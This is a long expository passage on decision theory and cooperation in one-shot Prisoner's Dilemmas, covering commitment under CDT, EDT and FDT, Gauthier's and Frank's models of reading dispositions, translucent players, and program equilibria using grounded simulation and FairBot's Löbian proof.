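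As in the hitchhiker case, someone gives you a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that you will afterwards give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that plenty of people would nonetheless pay the driver in one case and take both boxes in the other, which they see as a reason to distrust intuitions about either.

A follower of EDT cooperates with her twin as long as she doesn't know the twin's move. If she learns beforehand that the twin has cooperated, she defects, because defecting gets her 3 and cooperating only 2. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates the problem with a game like Hofstadter's, in which a postal worker who can predict nearly everyone's reply tells each player what the others will do before they post their cards. Each player then does better by defecting, even on hearing that all the others will cooperate. The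 information would help a player who had it alone, but when everyone has it, they all defect and do worse. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing the prediction.

A follower of EDT can therefore rescue her cooperation later than a follower of CDT can. She wants to commit as long as she hasn't yet learned what the other did, even if the other has already done it. A follower of CDT wants to commit only if the other hasn't yet made its prediction. If the link is strong enough, the answers are as follows:

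| | Other's move still hidden | You have seen the other cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT, no commitment** | defect | defect |
| **CDT, committed before the prediction** | cooperate | cooperate |
| **CDT, could commit only after the prediction** | defect | defect |
| **EDT, no commitment** | cooperate | defect |
| **EDT, committed before seeing the move** | cooperate | cooperate |
| **FDT and updateless theory** | cooperate | cooperate |

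### Becoming predictable in time

An agent who follows CDT can have reason to make herself trustworthy. If the traveller could sign a contract in the desert with a penalty of more than $1,000 for not paying, then under CDT she should sign it, because her signature would cause the driver to expect payment. Binding herself by resolve alone would also work if the driver could detect it.

Oesterheld gives an example where the timing is explicit. Twenty players each choose between $5,000 for themselves and $2,000 for each of the other nineteen. If everyone is generous, each gets $38,000, and if nobody is, each gets $5,000. In the morning, you learn that a powerful being will make nineteen exact copies of you tonight and that you will play against them tomorrow. You also receive a book on committing to things by self-hypnosis. If you follow CDT, you should spend the day reading it, because the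 copies will share any change you make to yourself before they are created.

Now suppose that the being made the copies last night. Hypnotising yourself today has no effect on them, so according to CDT you would lose $5,000 and gain nothing. The copies are still just as similar to you as before, and they are thinking the same thing.

Instead of making a separate commitment for each future case, a follower of CDT can adopt one rule now, which is to do whatever she would now have committed to doing. The rule applies only to predictions that others base on her from now on, so she still reasons as before about predictions they have already made. Yudkowsky and Soares think it damning that CDT tells its followers to abandon CDT for future problems and keep it for current ones. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

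Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, argues that the date of the commitment hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been modelling us closely enough to distinguish someone who has made the general commitment from someone who always followed FDT. That seems right for the driver in the desert. It is less reassuring when the two agents never have contact, because then my commitment can't cause your prediction, whichever came first. Oesterheld accordingly denies that a CDT agent that modified itself would cooperate with distant strangers it can't affect.

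DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses the same limit to question whether cooperative decision theories really "win". You benefit from being an agent that observers respond to by treating you well, but it doesn't follow that you benefit from acting as you would have wanted to commit to acting when you never had a chance to influence anyone. In his example, counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth an expected $4,950. But DiGiovanni argues that if you first hear of the game after the coin has come up tails, paying only makes you $100 poorer, so if anything, selection would work against agents who pay in this situation.

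The commenter interstice replied that an agent needn't foresee this particular game, because a sensible follower of CDT would commit early on to paying in all such games. One who didn't would end up with less. It is odd to call CDT the winner if its followers all turn themselves into something else. Chris_Leong made a similar point and added that trying to cultivate a habit is not the same as being the kind of person who has it. DiGiovanni answered that these agents would have a causal reason for every commitment they made, much as a consequentialist may follow rules because doing so has good consequences. They would still differ from followers of FDT wherever a commitment had no influence on anyone.

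I think interstice is right that a broad commitment will extend to cases where it does no good. DiGiovanni partly concedes this when he says that a policy-based theory may be the simplest generalization of the useful commitments. How far the commitment extends depends on how much the agent loses in those cases and how easily it can recognise them, and neither side offers measurements. Without them, an agent's good conduct towards people who could observe its character is only weak evidence about how it would treat a partner who couldn't.

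### Rational dispositions and rational acts

This leaves open whether the traveller is rational when she pays, or is only held to something she did earlier. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that she is rational. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) divides Gauthier's argument into two steps.

The first step of Gauthier's argument compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected value for her at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and acts like a straightforward maximiser towards everyone else. If both kinds are easy to recognise, constrained maximisers get 2 from each other in the running game, while straightforward maximisers get 0 from everybody, so it is rational to be a constrained maximiser. In the second step, Gauthier infers that if a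 disposition is rational, then so are the acts it produces, including giving up 1 when the other player can no longer respond.

Mintoff notes that the first step considers only two dispositions and assumes that everyone can see which one you have. He also thinks Gauthier is inconsistent about how agents treat other people's choices. When Gauthier's agents choose an act, they have to consider that others are choosing too, but when they choose a disposition, they take everyone else's as fixed.

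Parfit had already attacked the second step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him. The victim manages to turn himself into someone who visibly ignores threats. This is rational, because the bomber no longer gains anything by threatening him. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets the coconut that the victim has just picked. The victim ignores the threat and they both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. If he is right, it may be irrational for the traveller to pay, even though it was rational for her to become someone who would.

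The driver wants $1,000 and has no stake in whether paying it is rational, but it matters whether the traveller believes it is. If she agrees with Parfit, then at the cash machine she will see her disposition to pay as an obstacle and will get around it if she can, so the driver has to judge how strong that disposition is. If she agrees with Gauthier, she won't be looking for a way out of paying.

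In a 1994 article, Gauthier narrowed his claim, holding that you should stick to a plan only if carrying it out still leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test, since she is alive and only $1,000 poorer. So does Kavka's drinker, who gets a million dollars and a stomach ache. The man with the coconut fails, so he should hand the coconut over. In the running game, if you have cooperated, cooperating leaves me with 2, compared with the 0 I would have got as a known defector. If you have defected, cooperating leaves me with −1, so I should abandon the plan.

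Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several other arguments that a rational agent can hold firm, including the argument that it can be rational not to reconsider. The traveller could use this one, since she foresaw everything about the cash machine while she was still in the desert and has learned nothing since that would justify reconsidering.

### The case for and against functional decision theory

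Followers of FDT reject Parfit's split between the disposition and the act. They think paying the driver is rational even without an earlier commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. They add that a good theory shouldn't make its followers pay to avoid information, as a follower of EDT would by buying a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes. But their main argument is that followers of FDT end up with more of what they want.

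The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks you to imagine a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because someone known to refuse would probably not have been threatened. Schwarz calls this insane, since you have already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also doubts that followers of FDT do better in any neutral sense. If two agents face the same choice, such as whether to take one or both of two full boxes, the follower of CDT gets more. The follower of FDT does better only if you also count which choices each agent gets to face.

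In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option when you are certain what each one will bring. He then describes a case where FDT conflicts with this principle. The left-hand box contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take it. The right-hand box is safe but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, planted the bomb because she predicted you would take the right-hand box. According to MacAskill, you should take the left-hand box under FDT, because if your decision procedure had that output, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

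Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, defended this answer with updateless theory. He argued that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across all the ways things could have gone. By that standard, going left saves $100 almost every time, and you should do it unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill replies in effect that you are in front of a bomb, not in all those other situations. I don't see how either of them could persuade the other unless they first agree on whether a decision theory should assess acts or policies.

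But the worst cases for FDT involve threats and traps, and a trade is much milder. When I cooperate after you have cooperated, I give up 1 after already gaining 3. This still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but the loss is small, whereas following FDT's advice about the bomb means burning to death. One can reject that advice and still pay the driver, as Gauthier's later test allows.

Another of MacAskill's objections is more troubling for cooperation through prediction. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She can predict better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. An agent following FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation, like the one between the lesion and smoking, and take both boxes. It would then also defect against a partner who had predicted it from general facts about agents of its type, and those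 may be the only facts the partner has. There is also no clear line between such a predictor and one who models your reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on a decision procedure's output.

The theory has nevertheless been published in a leading philosophy journal. Levinstein and Soares defend it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT, including one where the best action is causally dominated. A draft of the paper lists Gauthier among those who had proposed related ideas. Schwarz had complained that the earlier paper left him out.

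### How to tell whether cooperation would survive

Anyone judging an agent that reasons causally can start by checking whether it committed itself before its partner collected the information used for the prediction. A commitment made on Tuesday cannot influence a prediction based on Monday's version of the agent.

Whether an agent cooperates at the last moment also depends on what it would lose by defecting. In the running game, a penalty of more than 1 is enough to deter defection. The agent's own values can also deter it, as in Schwarz's proposal to build agents that follow CDT but care about others. If I value your gains at more than a third as much as my own, it is worth giving up 1 so that you get 3, whatever you have predicted. (Strictly speaking, I am then no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.) This kind of cooperation is robust because it doesn't depend on any theory of prediction.

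Letting the agent move second is also informative. Mintoff reports that the philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested identifying constrained maximisers by their readiness to return cooperation when the other player has already moved. An uncommitted follower of EDT that sees its partner cooperate would defect and get 3, rather than cooperate and get 2. A follower of CDT may cooperate if it cares about its reputation, so the test is most informative when the agent believes that the round is its last and that nobody else will hear of its choice.

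The way an agent was trained can indicate whether it would still cooperate. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues on value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward each act tends to bring. Under certain assumptions, such an agent can only settle on policies it would still favour if it assumed it would follow them, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. He also quotes Scott Garrabrant on how this kind of learning could end cooperation between two similar agents. One of them occasionally defects at random to explore. The other can't predict a random defection, so the first agent gets more reward by defecting and learns to do it more often. The other then learns to expect defection, and they stop cooperating.

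The decision theory an agent says it follows is weaker evidence than any of these. DiGiovanni notes that two agents can use the same theory and still differ in how they model the problem or which evidence they notice. It is more useful to ask the agent why it would cooperate and check whether that reason would still apply after the prediction. An agent that answers "because then you will expect me to" loses that reason once you have formed your expectation, but it could still act on a reason like "because you cooperated".

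## Estimate how well the agents can read one another

An agent can have a lasting reason to cooperate and still gain nothing from it, because its partner can't tell it apart from an agent that will defect. Gauthier's first argument for constrained maximisation avoided this problem by assuming that everyone's disposition is visible, so that being a constrained maximiser is never a disadvantage, however rare other constrained maximisers are. But Gauthier knew that people's dispositions are only partly visible, and he called people translucent. We judge each other's trustworthiness all the time and presumably do better than guessing. Gauthier worked out how clearly people would have to see each other's dispositions for constrained maximisation to benefit them.

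### Gauthier's condition

Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers, who always defect. They meet at random and play once. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for one of its own kind with probability q, and the other exploits it. Otherwise they both defect. With the running payoffs,

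- a constrained maximiser gets 2rp − (1 − r)q on average, and
- a straightforward maximiser gets 3rq.

The constrained maximiser does better when

p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

Gauthier's own version, which *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) discusses, covers any payoffs on a scale from 0 for being exploited to 1 for exploiting someone else. If u″ is the payoff for mutual cooperation and u′ the payoff for mutual defection, the condition is

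p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)].

Adding 1 to each of the running payoffs and dividing by 4 puts them on this scale, so 3, 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Gauthier's formula then reduces to the simpler one above.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.9, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.15 |
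| 0.01 | 51 | 0.018 |

Cooperators can be rather poor judges of character where they are common, but they need to be very good ones where they are rare, because most of the people they might trust by mistake are then defectors. The ratio they need also depends on the payoffs. If the four payoffs were evenly spaced, the ratio would have to exceed 3 instead of 2 when r is one half, and 11 instead of 6 when r is one tenth.

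Because the condition depends on a ratio, caution can help constrained maximisers meet it. In a population that is half constrained maximisers, if they recognise each other 90% of the time but also trust half the defectors they meet, the ratio is 1.8 and the defectors do better. If they recognise each other only 20% of the time but trust 5% of defectors, the ratio is 4 and the constrained maximisers do better, although they miss most of their chances to cooperate.

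The condition also implies a tipping point. If p/q is 3, constrained maximisers do better only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. If people tend to adopt whichever disposition is doing better, the share of constrained maximisers will rise to 100% if it starts above a quarter and fall to zero if it starts below.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, corrects Gauthier's model for accidental exploitation, where one constrained maximiser trusts another who doesn't trust it back. With the running payoffs, these errors average out, because each act of trust lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. The same condition holds if p is simply the chance that one constrained maximiser trusts another and q is the chance that it trusts a defector.

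Franssen also objects that Gauthier's model fits only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This objection is more damaging to Gauthier, and it is close to Mintoff's complaint that Gauthier's agents take everyone else's disposition as fixed. It weakens the model as a proof that rational agents will become constrained maximisers. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a particular agent would gain by being cooperative in a particular population, because that agent is in the situation the model describes.

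It is also unclear what constrained maximisers are supposed to recognise in each other. Suppose each cooperates if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. Mintoff points out that two such agents could see each other's dispositions perfectly and still both defect, because neither has a reason to expect cooperation. Defining them instead as agents that cooperate with other constrained maximisers is circular, and nobody could use that definition to identify one. Campbell's suggestion, readiness to return cooperation when moving second, helps because an observer can check for it without already knowing who is a constrained maximiser.

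### Frank's signals of character

Gauthier's model takes p and q as given. The economist Robert Frank tried to explain where they come from in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy lead people to cooperate even when they would gain more by cheating, and that these emotions show in the face, voice and posture. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating you therefore has an advantage over someone who only calculates their own gain, as long as you can tell them apart and are free to choose your partners.

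Frank's model starts with two easy cases. If cooperators and defectors look alike, they pair up at random, defectors always do better, and cooperators die out. If they look different and anyone can see this without effort, cooperators pair up with each other and get 2, while defectors are left with one another, get 0, and die out.

The interesting case lies in between. Defectors imitate cooperators well enough that telling them apart takes effort, which costs c. Let h be the share of cooperators. A cooperator who makes the effort finds another cooperator and gets 2 − c. One who plays with whoever comes along gets 2h − (1 − h), or 3h − 1. So scrutiny is worth its cost when

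h < 1 − c/3.

If c is 0.6, the dividing line is 80%. When the share of cooperators is below that, they scrutinise their partners and get 1.4 while defectors get 0, so the share rises. Once it passes 80%, cooperators stop scrutinising their partners, defectors get 1 more than cooperators, and the share falls again. The population therefore stays near 80% cooperators, with a minority of mimics who exploit the cooperators' lack of scrutiny. Frank used payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0 and subtracted 1 for scrutiny, which put the line at 75%.

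There is no tipping point like Gauthier's here, because q is no longer constant. As cooperators become more common, they check others less carefully, and defectors fool more of them. An estimate of how well agents detect defectors in a suspicious population may therefore be much too high for a trusting one. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, find that some betrayal also remains when a customer can pay to simulate an AI agent before trusting it.

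### What people can tell from a conversation

Frank tested part of this theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma for money with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody would enforce the promises or tell them afterwards what a particular partner had done. Then, in separate rooms, they chose their moves and predicted their partners'.

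The experiment produced 198 predictions:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted cooperation** | 130 | 31 |
| **Predicted defection** | 16 | 21 |

When players predicted defection, they were right 57% of the time, which is clearly better than chance because only 26% of all moves were defections. But across all predictions they were right 76% of the time, compared with 74% for someone who predicted cooperation every time without meeting anyone.

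Gauthier's condition depends on two separate rates, not on overall accuracy, and we can calculate both from the table. Players expected cooperation from 89% of the partners who went on to cooperate and from 60% of those who went on to defect. If we treat these partners as two fixed types, p/q is 1.49, but with 74% cooperators the condition requires more than 1.68. The link between my choice and my partner's is also slightly too weak. If my partner copied its prediction of my choice, my cooperating would raise its chance of cooperating by 29 percentage points, but the running payoffs require 33.

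This comparison is rough because the players chose a move for each partner and may not have had fixed dispositions, and because the experiment's payoffs differed from those in the running game. It still suggests that half an hour's conversation gives people some information about each other, but perhaps not enough to make cooperation worthwhile when it costs 1 and brings 3.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main features of the experiment in three new studies and reanalysed the data from every replication they knew of. Their meta-analysis confirmed that people predict these choices better than chance. They consider this kind of evidence especially useful because the players have a reason to deceive each other, unlike participants in much of the research on judging character.

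Other researchers had less success when students chatted in groups of three and learned only afterwards that they would play the game. The students' guesses about one another were no better than chance. People who watched the conversations on video, without knowing that a game would follow, did best, but they clearly beat chance only when judging students of the opposite sex. The researchers also looked at four gestures that others had proposed as signs of a defector: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None predicted who would defect.

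One explanation for the difference is that players who know about the game can talk about it. They can ask each other for promises and watch how the promises are made, whereas a player who plans to defect has nothing to hide in small talk about courses and home towns. If so, a short conversation doesn't reveal character in general, and an observer will learn more by bringing up the choice itself.

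Knowing what group somebody belongs to can also help predict what they will do. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%. But the gap nearly disappeared among students who had half an hour to talk and were allowed to make promises, so a prediction based on the group would have been least useful where the players knew each other best.

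### Players who think a change of plan may leak

Besides reading each other's dispositions, the agents might pick up signs of a particular decision. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) imagine two large firms that can each sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued brings a heavy penalty. Each firm has to discuss its plans with its board first, and the discussion may leak. If a firm believes the other would respond to a leaked plan by suing too, it should not sue whenever the chance of a leak multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

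Ordinary game theory gives me one set of beliefs about what you will do, and I use it to evaluate all my options. A translucent player has a different set of beliefs for each way it might depart from its plan. Suppose I intend to cooperate and think you will cooperate with probability β. If I change my mind, I think you will notice with probability α and defect. Then

- keeping to my plan is worth 3β − 1, and
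- switching to defection is worth 3β(1 − α).

I should keep to my plan to cooperate when 3αβ > 1, where α is the probability that a change of plan would leak and β is the probability that you will cooperate. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) gives the general rule that αβ times the benefit of cooperation must exceed its cost. If I am certain that you mean to cooperate, I need to believe that a change of plan would leak more than a third of the time. If I think you are only 74% likely to cooperate, that threshold rises to about 45%.

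The product αβ equals the link strength d, since it is how much my defecting would lower your chance of cooperating. Causal decision theorists accept this link because my change of plan would cause yours. But it works only if you can still change your move after the leak. If you made your prediction yesterday and have already acted on it, a guilty look on my face today can't affect your move.

Halpern and Pass also ask which strategies remain possible if all the players are rational in this sense, believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, and so on. A player can then rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. In the running example, players can't rule out cooperating, because it might bring 2 while defecting might bring only 0. They can't rule out defecting either, because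 it might bring 3. Translucency makes cooperation rational for players with the right beliefs, but it gives them no reason to have those beliefs. It does rule out a stable outcome in which one player cooperates and the other defects, because the cooperator gets −1 and could be sure of at least 0 by defecting.

Capraro and Halpern use the idea to explain why people cooperate with anonymous strangers in laboratory games, where players communicate only through a computer and can't accidentally reveal a change of plan. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where a change of plan often does show. As support, they cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and other experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more or litter less.

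Capraro and Halpern's strongest evidence is a comparison by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. About 90% of people defected when they knew what the other player had chosen, but only 63% did when they didn't know. If you have already moved, my intentions can't leak to you in time, so a translucent player should defect. However, a follower of EDT would show the same pattern without believing in any leak, because she cooperates with someone similar only while she doesn't know the other's move. Capraro and Halpern say their model can be read as a formal account of "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their own reasoning influenced the other player's.

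The model also matches several patterns in how much people cooperate. In a public goods game where each unit contributed returns a fixed amount ρ to every one of N players, a translucent player should contribute when

αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ.

With ρ at one half, αβ has to exceed 1/2 in a group of three but only 1/9 in a group of ten. In experiments with games of this kind, larger groups do cooperate more. (In the public goods game that Kundu and colleagues analysed, the threshold rose with group size because ρ shrank as the group grew.) But when firms compete on price, the model implies that each firm needs more confidence in the others as their number grows, because a single rival who undercuts the rest takes the whole market. Experiments show less cooperation with more firms.

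None of this establishes that people cooperate because they feel translucent. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that an older theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, fits the same patterns. They also acknowledge that nobody had measured α or confirmed that players believe they are translucent. If their explanation is right, cooperation in the laboratory depends partly on a mistake, and players who came to understand how anonymous the game was should cooperate less.

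### Whether mimicry destroys the signal

If looking trustworthy makes others cooperate, defectors also benefit from looking trustworthy. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* emphasises this for games in which people can refuse to play. Anyone others believe to be cooperative has more partners to choose from, whether or not the belief is justified. Being trusted rather than avoided is worth even more to a defector than to an honest cooperator (3 rather than 2 with the payoffs in the running example).

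A signal can survive this if faking it takes more off the sender's payoff than giving it honestly does. Suppose everyone trusts those who show the signal and nobody else. A cooperator then gains overall by showing it if the deduction from her payoff is less than 2, and a defector loses overall by faking it if the deduction from his is more than 3. If a fake convinces people only some of the time, a smaller deduction is enough to deter it. At one chance in three, for example, any deduction above 1 makes faking unprofitable. A signal that takes the same amount off everyone's payoff can't separate the two groups in this way, because any deduction small enough to leave cooperators better off also leaves a defector with a perfect imitation better off.

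Frank thought that emotional expressions meet this condition because people have little deliberate control over some of the muscles and other bodily reactions involved. Someone who feels sympathy shows it without trying, while an impostor has to produce each part of the expression on purpose. He also argued that these expressions must have started as side effects of emotion, because a signal gives no advantage until others can read it. This origin makes them somewhat harder to mimic, because a defector may have to acquire the emotion to produce the side effect, and the emotion would make him less willing to defect.

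Spoken promises seem to be poor evidence of cooperation, since a defector can say "I'll cooperate" as easily as anyone else. They may still carry information if some people would feel guilty about breaking them, because those people are less likely to promise and then defect. But a person without a conscience can promise freely, so a listener still has to judge which sort of person is speaking.

A signal also doesn't have to be perfect. If half the population are constrained maximisers who recognise each other 90% of the time, they still do better by cooperating even if mimics fool them up to 45% of the time. In Frank's model, mimicry can also limit itself, because people check more carefully as mimics become more common. This works only if checking doesn't take too much effort and can still reveal the difference. Once perfect imitation takes no effort, closer checking is useless, p/q falls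 to 1, and Gauthier's condition fails even in a population made up almost entirely of cooperators.

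## Make sure that mutual modelling comes to an end

Prediction can fail even if nobody can fake a signal and each agent knows exactly how the other works, because each agent's choice depends on what it predicts the other will do. To work out what B will do, A has to work out what B predicts about A, which depends on what B thinks A predicts about B, and so on. People rarely notice the problem because they guess after two or three steps, but a program keeps going unless its instructions make it stop.

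The obvious program for returning cooperation is "run the other player's program on my code and do whatever it does". When two copies of it, A and B, play each other, the following happens:

1. A needs B's move, so it runs a simulation of B playing against A.
2. The simulated B needs A's move, so it runs a simulation of A playing against B.
3. The simulated A needs B's move, so it runs another simulation of B, and step 2 begins again.

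If two players simulate each other without end, no simulation returns a move, so neither player makes one. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) recalls a tournament that disqualified any program that ran too long.

The copying program fails only when both players use it. It works well against simpler opponents, cooperating with a program that always cooperates and defecting against one that always defects. It would even work between two shrewd players if one submitted it first and the other knew, because the second player's best reply would be a program that cooperates.

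A fixed limit on the number of simulations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose my program counts the levels of simulation and, at the tenth, cooperates without simulating further. Two copies of it will cooperate with each other. But your program can read the counter, cooperate in every simulation, and defect in the real game, where the counter is at zero.

### Grounded simulation

A program can avoid this by stopping at random. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. This program has no counter, so the other program receives the same input in the real game as in a simulation.

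When two copies meet, the chain of simulations reaches depth n with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it does the same, and so on back to the real players, so both always cooperate.

Let L be the average length of the chain. With probability e, a player runs no simulation. Otherwise it runs one, and the simulated program is then in the same position as the player was. So L = (1 − e)(1 + L), which gives

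L = (1 − e)/e.

A small e makes the chain long, but a large e makes the program easy to exploit. Suppose your program cooperates against mine with probability c. Mine then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c, so with the running payoffs you get

3[e + (1 − e)c] − c = 3e + (2 − 3e)c.

You get 3e if you always defect (c = 0), 2 if you always cooperate (c = 1), and something in between if you cooperate only some of the time. So defecting is no better than cooperating as long as e is at most 2/3. This is equivalent to the earlier condition on link strength, because your cooperating raises the chance that my program cooperates by 1 − e, which has to be at least 1/3.

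| e | Average length of the chain | What a constant defector gets | What the program gets from a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

So an average of one simulation is enough to make defection unprofitable. A smaller e is useful because it reduces losses to players who defect anyway.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying a simulation corresponds to the later ones, although the real game has only one round.

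Filan thought it wasteful for two such programs to go back and forth a hundred times to reach a predictable result. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise that the chain must end in cooperation and that every earlier step merely copies the result, and so skip to the answer. Such a compiler would already be proving something about the two programs instead of running them.

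### More than two players

With three players, the obvious extension is to cooperate with probability e and otherwise simulate both of the others. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − e) new ones on average. If e is below 1/2, this average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply forever. At e = 0.1, they die out only one time in nine. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this a "hydra of simulations". Setting e to 1/2 or more would prevent it, but the program would then cooperate with defectors at least half the time.

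Simulating only one other player, picked at random, works in some games but fails when a player has to know whom to punish. Suppose there are three players, and I simulate you and see you defect. I can't tell whether you defected unprovoked or were punishing the third player for a defection you saw in your own simulation.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program draw the length of the chain in advance. The program reads down a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every player, itself included, and gives each simulation a shortened copy of the list, so the simulated programs get a lower count and the depth can never exceed the original count. The program also receives the whole sequence of simulated moves, so it can identify who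 defected first.

The tree of simulations still branches, and if at least two of the programs have an e below 1/2, the average running time is infinite even though every run ends. But most of the branches are duplicates. If all the players read the same random list, each level has only as many different simulations as there are players, so a program that stores and reuses its results finishes in a reasonable time on average.

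With such a shared list, these programs can sustain any outcome in which every player gets more than the others could limit it to. If each player has a private list, they can't always do so. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the loot gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If the other two have private lists, they may notice a betrayal in different simulations, so that one hires a lawyer and the other doesn't. A pirate who runs off three times in four can average at least 10.66 pieces, so full cooperation isn't stable.

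The running game doesn't have this problem. Your cooperation is worth 3 to me whatever anyone else does, and Cooper and colleagues prove that private lists are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's move.

### Proof instead of simulation

An agent can also reason about its partner without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Arithmetic can express facts about programs because a program's code can be written as a number. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that the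 other program will too.

The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots play each other, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

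In fact both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ". The theorem is

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ,

where ⊢ means that the system can prove what follows. In words, if the system can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then it can prove φ itself.

This is surprising, because one would expect a reliable system to prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. For example, proving that "0 = 1" is true if it is provable amounts to proving that the system is consistent, and by the theorem the system could then prove that 0 = 1. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

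For the two FairBots, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument has five steps:

1. The first cooperates if it can prove that the second does, so □B → A.
2. The second cooperates if it can prove that the first does, so □A → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
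5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4 from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

In the reasoning Critch and colleagues outline for this case, a self-referential sentence replaces the regress. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, both FairBots cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.

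1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable, since a proof can be checked. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. FairBots that can find such a proof do cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both cooperate.
3. But that is exactly Ψ, so the first two steps have proved it.
4. Since Ψ is provable, step 2 implies that both cooperate.

Nobody has to follow A's thoughts about B's thoughts about A. The argument refers to itself once and ends there.

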